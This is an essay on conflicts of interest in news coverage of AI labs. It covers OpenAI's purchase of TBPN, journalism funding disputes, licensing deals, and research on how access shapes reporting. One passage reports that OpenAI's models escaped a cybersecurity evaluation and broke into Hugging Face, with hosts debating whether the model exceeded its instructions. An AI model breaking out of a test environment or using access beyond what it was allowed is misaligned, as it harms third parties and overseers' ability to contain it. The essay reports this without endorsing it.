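John Coogan and Jordi Hays, startup founders who had not worked as journalists, launched the show in October 2024. By spring 2025 they were broadcasting three hours every weekday. According to Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), they mixed industry gossip with friendly interviews and banged a giant gong to celebrate funding rounds.

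The two companies did not disclose the price, but the Financial Times put it in the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars. *The AI Sector's Crass Bid for Media Domination* (Futrelle, 2026) cites that figure and compares it with the $250 million that Jeff Bezos paid in 2013 for The Washington Post, which then sold about 450,000 copies on a weekday. TBPN had about 70,000 viewers per show and earned roughly $5 million from advertising in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage*. Even a price of $100 million would have been 20 times that revenue, and OpenAI planned to shut down the advertising business, so it was presumably paying for the hosts and their audience.

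Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff about the purchase in a message published by OpenAI (2026). She promised that TBPN would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, and said the agreement explicitly protected this. She also wrote that she looked forward to using the team's marketing talent outside the show. TBPN would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Altman also pledged editorial independence and called the hosts "genius marketers" in an interview, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Calls TBPN Hosts ‘Genius Marketers,’ Vows Editorial Independence*.

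The Decoder argued that these promises contradict each other because OpenAI pays the salaries and can replace the staff. But a contract can restrain an owner, and Semafor's *OpenAI’s talk show acquisition points to the industry’s image problem* (2026) quotes Lehane as saying the commitment to independence was "built into the agreement". OpenAI has not disclosed the terms, so viewers cannot tell what the hosts could do if it broke that commitment.

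Lehane also told Semafor that the show would be more effective if people recognized it as independent. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, similarly warned in comments to NPR that audiences may take an outlet less seriously if it looks like public relations. OpenAI therefore has a selfish reason to let the hosts criticize it now and then, though that reason is weakest when a story could seriously damage the company.

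On TBPN that day, Coogan responded that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show was live and nobody could approve their words beforehand. This is true, but an owner has little need to approve the words of people who already like the company. Altman invested in Coogan's first startup in 2013 and rescued it from a stalled financing with a five-minute phone call. Hays told viewers that everyone they had met at OpenAI was committed to getting AI right. He had said "it would destroy us" when a reporter at The Information asked him a year earlier about taking money from investors.

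### How TBPN has covered its owner

A good test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. TBPN's *HackingFace, White House $5B AI Science Bet, Travis Kalanick Joins* (2026) led with the story. The hosts read out criticism from Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said OpenAI might have prevented the escape by first using its models to look for flaws in its own systems. They also relayed the economist Alex Tabarrok's observation that Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese model because leading American models refused to help.

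One host thought the model had gone too far and that its instructions should at least have told it to stay inside the test environment. Tyler Cosgrove, a co-host, replied that OpenAI had told the model to look for exploits, so the break-in was less clearly a case of an AI pursuing the wrong goal than it seemed. They agreed that nobody could settle the matter without seeing the full instructions. The first host added that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had always been very careful when he used it.

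An independent technology show could have broadcast much the same conversation, but this is only modest evidence of TBPN's independence. The break-in was the biggest technology story of the day, and TBPN would have looked absurd if it had ignored it. The show returned to the incident on August 6, when TBPN (2026) lists a segment of more than eight minutes about OpenAI's account of it. A segment of similar length the next day was about OpenAI's first device.

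In the first 38 minutes of the July episode, nobody says aloud that OpenAI owns the show. Regular viewers surely know, and the screen may have shown a caption that a transcript would not include, but someone who found the episode as a podcast might not know. In the same 38 minutes, one of the hosts sensibly advises the audience to look up which companies a venture capitalist has backed before weighing that investor's opinion.

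It is hard to say whether the purchase made TBPN softer, because its coverage was never tough. Futrelle quotes Patrick Redford of the website Defector, who thought the show had already been "indistinguishable from marketing". Coogan said on the day of the sale that the show had never pursued scoops, and that when companies offered exclusives, its hosts suggested a newspaper instead. OpenAI therefore acquired a comfortable place for executives to talk rather than silencing an investigative outlet. Executives who talk there have a little less need to face a reporter like Farrow.

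Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) raised the question of whether executives from competing companies would still appear on the show. On the day of the announcement, TBPN listed 29 sponsors, including Google's Gemini. By August 6, its *More Details on OpenAI-Hugging Face, SpaceX SPV Investors Get Rugged* listed ten, and Gemini was gone. The old arrangement also had conflicts of interest, since Google was paying a show that covered Google, but with 29 sponsors, TBPN could risk annoying one. It now depends mainly on OpenAI, which is one of its most frequent subjects.

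### The NBC News dispute

OpenAI has objected to AI coverage funded by those with an interest in the technology. In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that the company had quietly made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid the story's author.

The money came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms for several months. The Future of Life Institute, which warns about the dangers of AI, helps fund Tarbell and was mentioned in NBC's story. NBC quietly added a disclosure. According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated about the funding, not the reporting, and he doesn't mention the company disputing any facts. OpenAI declined to comment to him.

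NBC should have disclosed the connection from the start, because readers of a story about a company threatening its critics would want to know that one of those critics helps pay the reporter. But readers can't judge from the funding whether OpenAI made the threats. The nonprofits could produce any letters they had received, and OpenAI could have denied sending them. Readers have better reason to be wary of the parts that depend on the reporter's judgment, such as how sympathetically the story portrays the nonprofits.

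Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said the center keeps a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' work and "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Tani that the fellows answer to editors at those publications. This protection is stronger than the one at TBPN, because Tarbell does not own NBC and cannot dismiss its editors.

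Even with a firewall, donors who worry about AI can get more scrutiny of AI companies by paying for more reporters on the subject, without suggesting any stories. Tarbell's other backers include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which manages the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so OpenAI could fairly point out that some of Tarbell's money has links to a competitor. But Tani found that fellows had written stories critical of both labs, and some that were positive about AI.

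Tani still thought editors should hesitate before hosting reporters paid by a group with a point of view, given how little the public trusts the media. He disclosed that Semafor had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the agreement without publishing any of the fellow's work. A leading thinker on media ethics declined his request for comment because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

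His caution is reasonable, but newsrooms accept the fellows because money is short. Without a fellow, many of them would probably have nobody covering AI full-time, which would suit the labs.

### Licensing deals and newsroom training

OpenAI pays many of the publishers that investigate it through content-licensing deals. These deals let an AI company use a publisher's articles, typically to train models and to answer users' questions with summaries and links. The Atlantic and Vox Media announced deals with OpenAI on May 29, 2024. Condé Nast, which owns The New Yorker and Wired, followed that August.

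Vox published Piper's second report on OpenAI's exit agreements only a week before its parent company, Vox Media, made a deal with OpenAI. Contracts of this size usually take longer than a week to negotiate, so Vox Media was probably already discussing terms when the report came out. Its business side either did not try to stop Piper or tried and failed.

Critical coverage continued after the deals. In 2025 The Atlantic published Hao's account of how Murati and Sutskever had come to doubt Altman's fitness to lead. The New Yorker ran Farrow and Marantz's investigation 20 months after Condé Nast signed. The Verge, which belonged to Vox Media when Vox signed its deal, then interviewed Farrow at length about Altman's honesty.

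These examples make it hard to argue that OpenAI bought silence. They are less useful for detecting smaller effects, because an editor would find it very awkward to kill a major investigation by Ronan Farrow. If licensing money changes coverage, it more likely affects whether an editor assigns a reporter to spend a week on a minor complaint about ChatGPT. Readers never hear about the stories an editor didn't assign, so the published record cannot rule this out.

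A publisher's finances can also give it a reason to cover a lab harshly. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and it could benefit if the public came to see OpenAI as careless with other people's property. Neither that possible benefit nor The Atlantic's licensing income proves either publication's reporting wrong.

Filmmakers face similar pressures. The Daily Beast's *Trump-Friendly Studio Abruptly Drops Movie About Tech Giant* reported that Amazon abandoned a film portraying Altman as a schemer after striking major deals with OpenAI. Although the timing looks bad, it does not establish why Amazon dropped the film, since studios drop films for many reasons.

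Some labs also support journalism more directly. Axios announced in January 2025 that it would expand into four more American cities, with OpenAI paying part of the cost. Axios nevertheless published Mills's November 2026 report about employees at OpenAI and Anthropic who feared their companies' unreleased models.

OpenAI also trains journalists. Evan Hirsch, a former NBC News producer who helps lead OpenAI's efforts to get newsrooms to adopt its tools, hosted OpenAI Academy's *On the air with AI* (2026), a session about how TBPN uses AI. Cosgrove, one of TBPN's hosts, was the guest, helping OpenAI reach other journalists seven weeks after Simo wrote that she wanted to use the TBPN team's talents outside the show.

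Training creates a milder conflict of interest than a salary, since a reporter who learns to search documents with ChatGPT can still investigate OpenAI. But Hirsch's biography on the Academy's site says he works with OpenAI's Global Affairs team, and Lehane's job title also includes "global affairs". Newsrooms that accept the training also build a relationship with people whose work includes improving the company's reputation.

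### A fiancé at Anthropic

Personal ties can create a conflict of interest even when no company pays the writer. Casey Newton, who founded the technology newsletter Platformer and hosts the podcast Hard Fork with Kevin Roose, discloses such a tie at the top of his columns on AI. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) opens with a disclosure that his fiancé works at Anthropic and links to a fuller ethics statement.

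Readers learn from that opening line that Newton has a personal reason to want Anthropic to do well, and probably a financial one, through his fiancé's equity. Investors valued the company at $965 billion when the column appeared. The tie matters just as much when Newton writes about OpenAI, because bad news for OpenAI can help Anthropic, its main competitor.

The line omits what the fiancé does at Anthropic and how much equity he has. More importantly, readers cannot learn from any disclosure whether the tie changed the column. Newton may be kinder to Anthropic than he would otherwise be, or harder on it to prove that he is fair, so readers have to look at what he wrote.

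In this case, Newton wrote about Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Newton took the accusation seriously and noted that people can reasonably suspect AI companies of using such warnings as marketing. An AI company's public relations department probably would not have wanted that column. But he also admitted that Coxon's post had made little impression on him at first, because other Anthropic employees had already resigned over safety, and he blamed the bubble he lives in. Because Newton disclosed the relationship, readers may wonder how much his fiancé contributes to that bubble.

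Newton's engagement is also relevant to *Machine Gods*, his and Roose's November 2026 account of early Anthropic. According to NPR's summary, it describes a company that treated business as an afterthought. The engagement is a good reason to check that description, but the evidence that the description is too generous comes from Roose's 2023 article. The engagement may not explain the mistake, since Roose shared the byline and had seen the launch preparations himself.

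## What research shows about access and the tone of coverage

It is hard to tell from a single article whether the writer's access or personal ties changed it, because readers can't compare it with what the same writer would have written without them. Researchers instead compare many articles on the same subject by reporters who are close to the people they cover and reporters who are not. They have mostly studied war and business news rather than coverage of AI labs.

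### Reporters who traveled with the troops

In 2003 the Pentagon let about 600 journalists travel with American and allied units invading Iraq. Each of these embedded reporters lived and traveled with one unit and could not switch to another. According to *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, an article in Contexts by the sociologist Andrew Lindner, they had to sign a contract that let the military review their reports before release, escort them at all times and dismiss them for any reason. Other reporters covered the invasion from hotels in Baghdad or drove around the country on their own, which gave researchers a rare chance to compare the two groups.

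Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2004), in *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units*, examined 291 articles from four large American newspapers. The articles came from the first five days of the invasion of Iraq and, for comparison, from five days each of the 1991 Gulf War and the war in Afghanistan. Four raters scored each article's tone toward the military on seven-point scales, such as unfavorable to favorable. Articles by embedded reporters averaged 4.27, compared with 3.42 for those by other reporters. Embedded reporters' articles also made individual soldiers seem more trustworthy, scoring 4.66 compared with 3.92 on a five-point scale.

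The midpoint of a seven-point scale is 4, so the embedded reporters' coverage was close to neutral and the others' was mildly unfavorable. The embedded coverage was far from propaganda, but the gap was large, at about one standard deviation. The difference in framing was larger. Pfau and colleagues called an article "episodic" if it concentrated on particular people and events rather than on context and general evidence. On a five-point scale, embedded reporters' articles averaged 4.56 and others' averaged 2.82. Someone who read only embedded reporters would have learned a good deal about life in one unit and much less about the purpose of its missions.

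The raters all worked in military public affairs. Pfau and colleagues argued that any bias would have affected both groups of articles, but the raters worked out from the text whether a reporter was embedded, so they may have expected embedded reporters' articles to be friendlier. The comparison also seems to mix wars. The researchers scored the framing of 156 articles by non-embedded reporters but only 128 articles about Iraq, so some of the 156 must be about the earlier wars. This probably did not cause the gap in tone, because the averages for the three wars were close, between 3.5 and 3.9.

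Pfau and colleagues also expected newspapers to cover Iraq more favorably than the earlier wars because so many reporters were embedded, but the coverage was not more favorable. Access may make one reporter's articles friendlier without making the press as a whole friendlier, as long as other reporters can work without access.

Later researchers mostly found the same difference in tone. Haigh, Pfau and colleagues studied the same four newspapers in *A comparison of embedded and nonembedded print coverage of the U.S. invasion*, added coverage of the occupation, and again found significant differences. But the effect was not always large. *Contexts* cites a 2005 comparison of television news in which 9 percent of embedded reporters adopted a supportive tone, against 5.6 percent of the others.

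Lindner measured what reporters covered rather than their tone, which he thought was the wrong thing to measure. He and two assistants collected up to five articles by each English-language print reporter in Iraq during the first six weeks of the war, for a total of 742 articles by 156 reporters. Embedded reporters used a soldier as a source in 93 percent of their articles, more than twice as often as independent reporters who could travel freely. Embedded reporters mentioned civilian deaths in 12 percent of their articles, compared with 30 percent for independent reporters and half for reporters based in Baghdad. At least 2,100 civilians died during that period.

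About half of the embedded reporters' articles covered combat or troop movements, contrary to some critics' charge that they were writing fluff. The reporters missed civilian deaths largely because they could not leave their units to look for them. George C. Wilson, who was embedded for *National Journal*, compared himself to the second dog on a sled team, which sees the dog in front and whatever passes on either side but cannot stop to explore.

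Despite Lindner's figures, newspaper readers may have heard a good deal about civilian deaths, because an editor with one reporter in a tank column and another in Baghdad would naturally ask them for different stories. But embedded reporters wrote 71 percent of the front-page articles in his sample, so readers were most likely to see the military's side of the war. Reporters in Baghdad also had a narrow view. Iraqi officials escorted many of them around the city in the first weeks, and they wrote much less about soldiers than embedded reporters did.

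Some embedded reporters published facts that badly embarrassed the military. In March 2003 William Branigin of *The Washington Post* was with an Army unit when it fired on a vehicle carrying an Iraqi family at a checkpoint. He reported that the captain shouted at his men for not firing a warning shot soon enough, which was hard to reconcile with the official account. In November 2004 Kevin Sites, who was embedded with Marines for NBC, filmed one of them shooting a wounded and apparently unarmed man in a Fallujah mosque. A reporter without access would have struggled to get either story. But a company can usually choose what a visiting reporter sees, which the Army could not do at the checkpoint.

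### Chief executives and the business press

For *Meet the Press*, Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and conducted 18 follow-up interviews. They found that the journalists relied heavily on private conversations with company managers, who often reacted badly to unfavorable articles. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research site, 63 percent of the journalists were very likely to use private contacts with management when covering a firm, compared with 49 percent who were very likely to use the annual and quarterly reports that companies file with regulators.

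*Avoiding Bad Press* (Westphal and Deephouse, 2011), which drew partly on a large survey, found that chief executives tended to ingratiate themselves with journalists after reporting low earnings, and that journalists then wrote more positively about their companies. In a passage quoted by Talking Biz News, the researchers wrote that journalists who had become friendly with an executive were more reluctant to include very negative information about the company's performance, or to explain that performance in ways that reflected poorly on the executive. Readers could notice explanations that spare the executive by comparing articles, but would have trouble noticing information that was left out.

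Westphal and Deephouse also found that executives punished journalists for negative articles by limiting or ending contact with them, and that this deterred other journalists from writing negatively about the company later. This is the best evidence that refusing to speak to a reporter, as OpenAI did with Karen Hao, can affect people besides that reporter. Some caution is needed, since executives may not admit to flattery or revenge in a survey, and few journalists like to think that either influences them.

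In *Persona Non Grata*, Shani and Westphal (2016) studied how ties among chief executives help explain which of them keep their distance from journalists who write negatively about corporate leaders. If an executive's friends do the same, a reporter could lose sources at several companies over one harsh article.

Executives also defend one another. Westphal, Park and colleagues (2012), in *Helping Other CEOs Avoid Bad Press*, studied large and mid-sized American companies from 1999 to 2007. The head of a food-processing company told them that after he reported weak earnings in 1997, the head of a large food retailer put in a good word for him with a newspaper reporter. When the retailer had weak earnings a little more than a year later, the food-processing executive felt obliged to tell a reporter that the industry was entirely to blame. The researchers found that such support from another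 executive improved coverage more than an executive's praise of his own leadership, presumably because the speaker seemed to have nothing to gain.

In 2003 the economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales argued that financial journalists may feel obliged to cover a company positively in exchange for access. Xu (2024) tested this idea in *News Bias in Financial Journalists' Social Networks*, using merger news in *The Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times* from 1997 to 2016. He assumed that a reporter had a working relationship with a company after writing several exclusive stories about it within a year. He then compared articles about the same merger. If the *Journal*'s reporter had a relationship with the buyer and the *Financial Times*'s reporter did not, the merger could not explain why one article was gentler.

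Reporters with working relationships used about 37 percent fewer negative words than reporters without ties. Reporters who had attended the same college as the buyer's chief executive used about 20 percent fewer. Reporters with ties were also more likely to quote the chief executive and included less numerical analysis.

A gentle article may still be more accurate, because a reporter with good sources may know that a merger is better than it looks. Xu tested this against share prices. When a reporter with ties published an article, the buyer's shares did better that day than those of other buyers, but the advantage was gone after about 40 trading days. If the reporter had reported genuine good news, the gain should have lasted.

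Xu's comparison is unusually careful, but it doesn't show why reporters with ties were gentler. Exclusives may have made them grateful, or companies may have given exclusives to reporters who already liked them. Xu also used cases in which a reporter with ties happened to change jobs shortly before a merger, and the difference remained. This makes it unlikely that the difference arose because companies with better mergers had more friends in the press, but those friends could still have been lenient from the start. Some may also have been thinking about their careers, since reporters with ties were 17 percent more likely than others to later work for firms in the industry they had ties to.

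*Social connections between media and firm executives* (Ru, Xue and colleagues, 2020) found a similar pattern in about two million Chinese news articles. When the head of a company and the head of a news outlet came from the same school or hometown, the outlet covered the company more often and more positively. Its articles also moved share prices less, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the articles contained less information. Both the positive tone and the lack of information were less pronounced for large companies and those followed by more financial analysts. The study examined ties between bosses, not reporters' access, and the researchers chose China partly because they expected companies could pressure the press more easily there.

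Knowing an industry well can also improve a reporter's work. Li (2015) studied 296,497 *Wall Street Journal* articles for a dissertation, *The Hidden Face of the Media*, and found that stories by experienced and reputable journalists were more informative about companies' future earnings. Experience and access are different, but reporters usually gain them together, so a newsroom that avoided reporters with good company contacts would probably lose some of its most useful ones.

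### Omission and tone

These researchers were measuring several different pressures, which can affect an article in different ways:

| Pressure | Likely effect on the article | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses a sympathetic reporter | Mostly tone | No direct test, though it could explain part of Xu's result |
| The reporter can see only some places and people | Omission | Lindner's count of civilian deaths, in *Controlling the Media in Iraq* |
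| The reporter comes to like people after spending time with them | Mostly tone | Pfau and colleagues' ratings of embedded reporters |
| The reporter returns a favor | Both | Westphal and Deephouse on ingratiation, and Xu on exclusives |
| The reporter fears losing access | Omission, including stories never written, and some softening of tone | Westphal and Deephouse on retaliation |

The evidence is strongest for limited visibility, because it doesn't depend on what reporters feel. Even a reporter who dislikes the army can't describe a street she never reached. The evidence for sympathy is less certain because nobody assigned reporters to units at random, and those who already admired soldiers may have been more willing to travel with them. Fear of losing access is the hardest to measure, because researchers can't count the critical stories that reporters decide not to pursue.

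### What carries over to AI labs

AI news depended heavily on companies well before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), by J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford's Reuters Institute, analyzed coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about the industry's products, announcements or initiatives, and about a third of the sources came from industry. The proportions may be quite different now that AI companies are regular subjects of lawsuits, leaks and political disputes. Such counts are also weak evidence about access, since a spokesperson and an employee speaking without permission may both count as industry sources.

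A reporter's limited view probably matters about as much at an AI lab as it did in Iraq. Many of the people affected by Anthropic's decisions never enter its building, including the authors whose pirated books Gideon Lewis-Kraus did not mention when he vouched for its staff. The harm is not comparable to civilian deaths, but his problem was similar to that of the embedded reporters, who seldom heard from anyone but the people around them.

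Reporters at AI labs are likely to feel less sympathy for the people they cover than embedded war reporters do. Pfau and colleagues attributed some of the embedded reporters' warmth to the trust that people quickly develop in danger, and one reporter told an interviewer that his survival depended on the people he was covering. Kevin Roose did not depend on anyone at Anthropic in that way. But visits to labs can last much longer than the five days of fighting that Pfau and colleagues examined. Greg Kohs filmed at DeepMind for about six years, long enough to become fond of people without sharing danger with them.

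Reporters could fear losing access more when they cover AI labs than when they cover ordinary business news. A business reporter shunned by one chief executive can write about thousands of other companies, but OpenAI is one of the few labs that every AI reporter needs to cover. Xu's reporters, who had several exclusives from the same company in a year, are more like beat reporters than a magazine writer who visits once. Matteo Wong's harsh Atlantic article about Anthropic fits the idea that a magazine writer has less to lose.

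Executives defending one another is probably less of a problem, because the heads of the leading labs compete for the same researchers and customers, and several dislike each other. In a leaked memo, for example, Dario Amodei called OpenAI's employees gullible.

Ru and colleagues' finding about financial analysts is encouraging because it suggests that friendly reporters become more careful when readers can get information elsewhere. Outside researchers already test the labs' models, but few of them can observe how the staff make decisions. Financial analysts have had good reason to follow Anthropic since it went public in November 2026, but they will probably focus more on its revenue than on whether its safety researchers feel able to object.

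### How to compare authorized and unauthorized reporting

None of these researchers compared authorized with unauthorized coverage of AI labs in this way, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. A good study would have to classify individual passages rather than whole articles, since most long articles about the labs mix both kinds of coverage. For each factual claim, researchers would record whether it came from someone the company had made available, an unauthorized source or a public record. They would have to ask the reporters about many of the anonymous sources.

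Researchers could then compare passages about the same lab, the same subject and the same few weeks, much as Xu compared articles about the same merger. Otherwise, if reporters turned to unauthorized sources during a scandal, researchers might attribute the harsher coverage to the sources rather than the scandal. The people rating tone should not know who wrote a passage or how the writer got the information, which would avoid the problem with Pfau's raters.

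To measure what articles leave out, researchers would need a list of facts that were true when the articles appeared but became public only later. Lawsuits and leaks have revealed quite a few, such as the terms of OpenAI's exit agreements. The list should also include facts that reflect well on a lab, such as Amodei's reported refusal to drop Anthropic's costly biological-weapons filters. If the list contained only embarrassing facts, unauthorized reporting would look more complete almost by definition.

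The hardest problem is that the company chooses the reporters. Ideally, a lab would admit qualified applicants by lottery, and researchers would compare their articles with those of the applicants who lost. A communications office seems very unlikely to agree to this. A more realistic request would be for a list of everyone who had asked to visit, whether or not they were admitted. Researchers could then check whether the reporters the company admitted had already been writing more favorably about AI companies than those it refused.

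Researchers would also need about 17 articles of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap in tone as large as the one Pfau and colleagues found, and about 64 of each if the gap were half that size. A few writers have produced many of the long articles about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several articles by one person provide less evidence than the same number by different people. The study might therefore detect a large effect of access on tone but miss a moderate one.

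## How to judge a report on an AI lab's culture

A reader with a single article can't run a study like that, but can often work out how the reporter came by each claim. Eight questions help:

- Who proposed the story? A company that invites a reporter has usually chosen the moment and has some idea of what it wants to show. A source who contacts a reporter has also chosen the subject. A claim is more convincing if it doesn't serve whoever set the story in motion.
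- Who chose the people interviewed? If the press office picked them, the interviews establish only that the lab has some contented staff. People who volunteer to talk have picked themselves, often because something went wrong.
- Who was in the room? An employee has a reason to give the safe answer when a press officer or a manager is listening.
- What was off limits? A reporter who saw no sign of a quarrel has learned little if the people likely to quarrel work on a closed floor.
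- Who controlled publication? If a company could cut a passage, readers see only the passages it was willing to leave in.
- What documents support the claim? A dated document fixes the wording, and other people can check it. It has to support the claim itself, though. Altman's signature on OpenAI's incorporation papers, for example, does not show that he knew about the ban on criticism.
- What does the company dispute? Companies usually correct errors when they can. A specific denial with evidence should lower a reader's confidence, while a reply that changes the subject should not. Silence is harder to interpret, because lawyers often advise it.
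- What was about to be launched or sold? A company wants goodwill before a launch or a share sale, and a competitor or a litigant may want the opposite.

The answers can differ from one claim to the next. Roose, for instance, was Anthropic's guest in 2023 but also used a leaked fundraising document. When an invited writer doesn't mention who picked the interviewees, it is safest to assume the company had a say.

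### How far one piece of evidence should move a reader

Evidence for a claim is useful to the extent that it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader starts by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a lab punishes staff who raise safety concerns. A reporter then publishes one of the findings below. The numbers are invented.

| Finding | Chance of this if the lab punishes critics | Chance of this if it does not | Reader's new estimate that it punishes them |
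|---|---|---|---|
| With a press officer present, an engineer says anyone can raise concerns | 85% | 95% | 47% |
| In private, a former employee who is free to criticize the lab says the same | 30% | 80% | 27% |
| The reporter obtains a signed contract that cancels critics' equity | 30% | 1% | 97% |
| The reporter looks for such a contract and finds none | 70% | 99% | 41% |

The last column comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs. The reader divides the first percentage by the second and multiplies the result by the starting odds. A 50 percent chance means odds of 1 to 1, so the contract raises them to 30 to 1, or about 97 percent. The engineer's remark changes the starting odds only slightly, multiplying them by 0.89, because an engineer the company put forward would probably say it at either kind of lab.

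Ten such remarks would lower the estimate to about 25 percent if each were separate evidence. But if the press office chose all ten engineers, their remarks are mostly the same evidence repeated, so the estimate should fall less.

Documents can be weak evidence too. If 20 percent of harmless labs used the same contract because their lawyers had copied it from a standard form, finding it would raise the estimate only to 60 percent. Piper was therefore sensible to ask employment lawyers whether OpenAI's exit terms were normal. The bottom row of the table shows that failing to find a contract doesn't clear a lab, since in this example most labs that punish critics have no such contract or keep it hidden.

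### What a dozen complaints can establish

The number of anonymous sources in an article is a poor measure of how common a complaint is, though readers tend to treat it as one. Suppose a lab has 3,000 employees and 2 percent of them, or 60 people, are unhappy. A reporter could find a dozen critics by reaching one in five of them. At a second lab of the same size, 30 percent, or 900 people, are unhappy. A reporter there could also find a dozen critics, and both articles would cite "twelve employees".

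The same arithmetic applies to praise. Even the unhappier lab has 2,100 employees with no complaint, far more than its press office would need to fill a visitor's week with interviews.

A reader would learn much more from knowing how many people the reporter approached. If a reporter contacted 40 employees without knowing their views and 12 of them complained, the report would be very unlikely to describe the first lab, where we would expect about one complaint from a group that size. It also helps to know where the critics work. Twelve complaints from a safety team of 15 would be alarming even if everyone else at the company were satisfied.

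If twelve people independently describe the same meeting, it almost certainly took place, even if few of their colleagues share their opinion of it. Anonymous sources are therefore more credible about what happened than about what "many employees" think.

### Two articles about Anthropic, side by side

Roose's 2023 article and Mills's November 2026 Axios article both describe worried people at Anthropic. Roose was invited, while Mills relied on people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI.

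| Question | Roose, July 2023 | Mills, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | Anthropic invited him | Probably Mills or a source |
| Who chose the interviewees? | Probably Anthropic in part, though Roose added an outside critic | Mills and whoever was willing to talk |
| Who was in the room? | Colleagues, at least at lunch and in product meetings | Probably nobody from the press office |
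| What was off limits? | No formal limits are known, but Roose could not tell whether Anthropic's safety method worked | The unreleased models that the sources feared |
| Who controlled publication? | The New York Times | Axios, which has accepted OpenAI's money to expand its local news |
| What documents support it? | A leaked fundraising document, on money rather than mood | None known |
| What did Anthropic dispute? | Amodei answered the main criticism at length | It did not deny the debates, but said it might slow down or hold back |
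| What was being launched or sold? | Claude 2, the same day | Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading five days earlier |

Roose's claim that the staff were afraid of AI holds up well despite the launch. He heard these fears for weeks, and Amodei's 2022 memo to colleagues supports the claim. There is more reason to doubt the impression that Anthropic was unusually conscientious, because Roose would have needed to spend a similar amount of time at another lab to judge that.

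The best-supported claim in Mills's article is that people inside the companies were arguing about whether to release their strongest models. Anthropic had a chance to deny this and didn't. The claim that many employees thought nobody could release those models safely is weaker, for the reason shown in the 3,000-person example. The weakest claim is the sources' fear that executives would choose profits over safety, because it is a prediction.

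The timing makes the sources slightly more credible. Alarming news could have lowered the price of Anthropic's newly listed shares, so any employees who owned some were speaking against their financial interest. This doesn't apply to sources who worked elsewhere.

### Whether readers can do this

Experiments suggest that many readers miss even obvious clues that an article is sponsored. In *Going Native* (2016), Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans showed people a sponsored article designed to look like news. Readers were more likely to recognize it as advertising if its label used a plain word such as "advertising" or "sponsored", and if the label appeared in the middle or at the bottom rather than at the top. In *Reducing Native Advertising Deception* (2019), Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski tested a nationally representative sample of 738 American adults. Fewer than one in ten recognized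 a sponsored article as advertising, though younger and better-educated readers did somewhat better.

Those articles carried labels, but an authorized profile of a lab has none because it isn't an advertisement. Readers have to infer the company's influence from details such as an escort or a launch date. People who missed the word "sponsored" seem unlikely to make that inference unprompted.

Readers are more alert to anonymous sources, but their suspicion is crude. Miglena Sternadori and Esther Thorson (2009) reported their main finding in the title *Anonymous Sources Harm Credibility of All Stories*. *Anonymous Sources Hurt Credibility of News Stories across Cultures* (Ivanka Pjesivac and Rachel Rui, 2014) compared American and Chinese readers and found a similar effect. Some suspicion is healthy, but a reader who distrusts every anonymous claim equally will treat a rumor about engineers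 worshipping Claude much like an account that two dozen people gave separately. That reader will also give too much credit to a named executive with a product to sell.

News organizations have tried to help readers judge a story by printing a box that explains why and how they reported it. *Building Trust* (Center for Media Engagement at the University of Texas at Austin, 2019) found that such a box improved readers' opinion of the news organization. But *You Ain't Seen Nothing Yet* (Michael Karlsson, Christer Clerwall and Lars Nord, 2014) tested several forms of openness on about 1,300 Swedes and found almost no effect on credibility. The results may not conflict, since a prominent box is easier to notice than some of the features the Swedish readers saw.

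Trust is also the wrong thing to measure. A box that made readers trust every story more would benefit the publisher, but it wouldn't help readers tell a careful investigation from a profile shaped by the lab. A more useful experiment would give some readers a well-sourced article and others a badly sourced one, with honest boxes on both, and test whether the boxes widened the gap in how much readers believed.

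### Evaluators with a desk inside the lab and a right to publish

A company that lets a reporter in can usually withdraw its cooperation without giving a reason, and the reporter knows it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how outside organizations that evaluate AI systems for dangers worked briefly inside Anthropic in March 2026 and inside OpenAI that summer. In the autumn, both labs announced longer stays, with written terms about what the evaluators could publish. The evaluators study models and safety practices more than office life, but their agreements show that a lab can give outsiders access without gaining the right to approve their conclusions.

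Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic does not pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees.

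Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to redact information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may tell the public whether it considers the redactions justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they covered.

A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Two of the four described their own terms in more detail:

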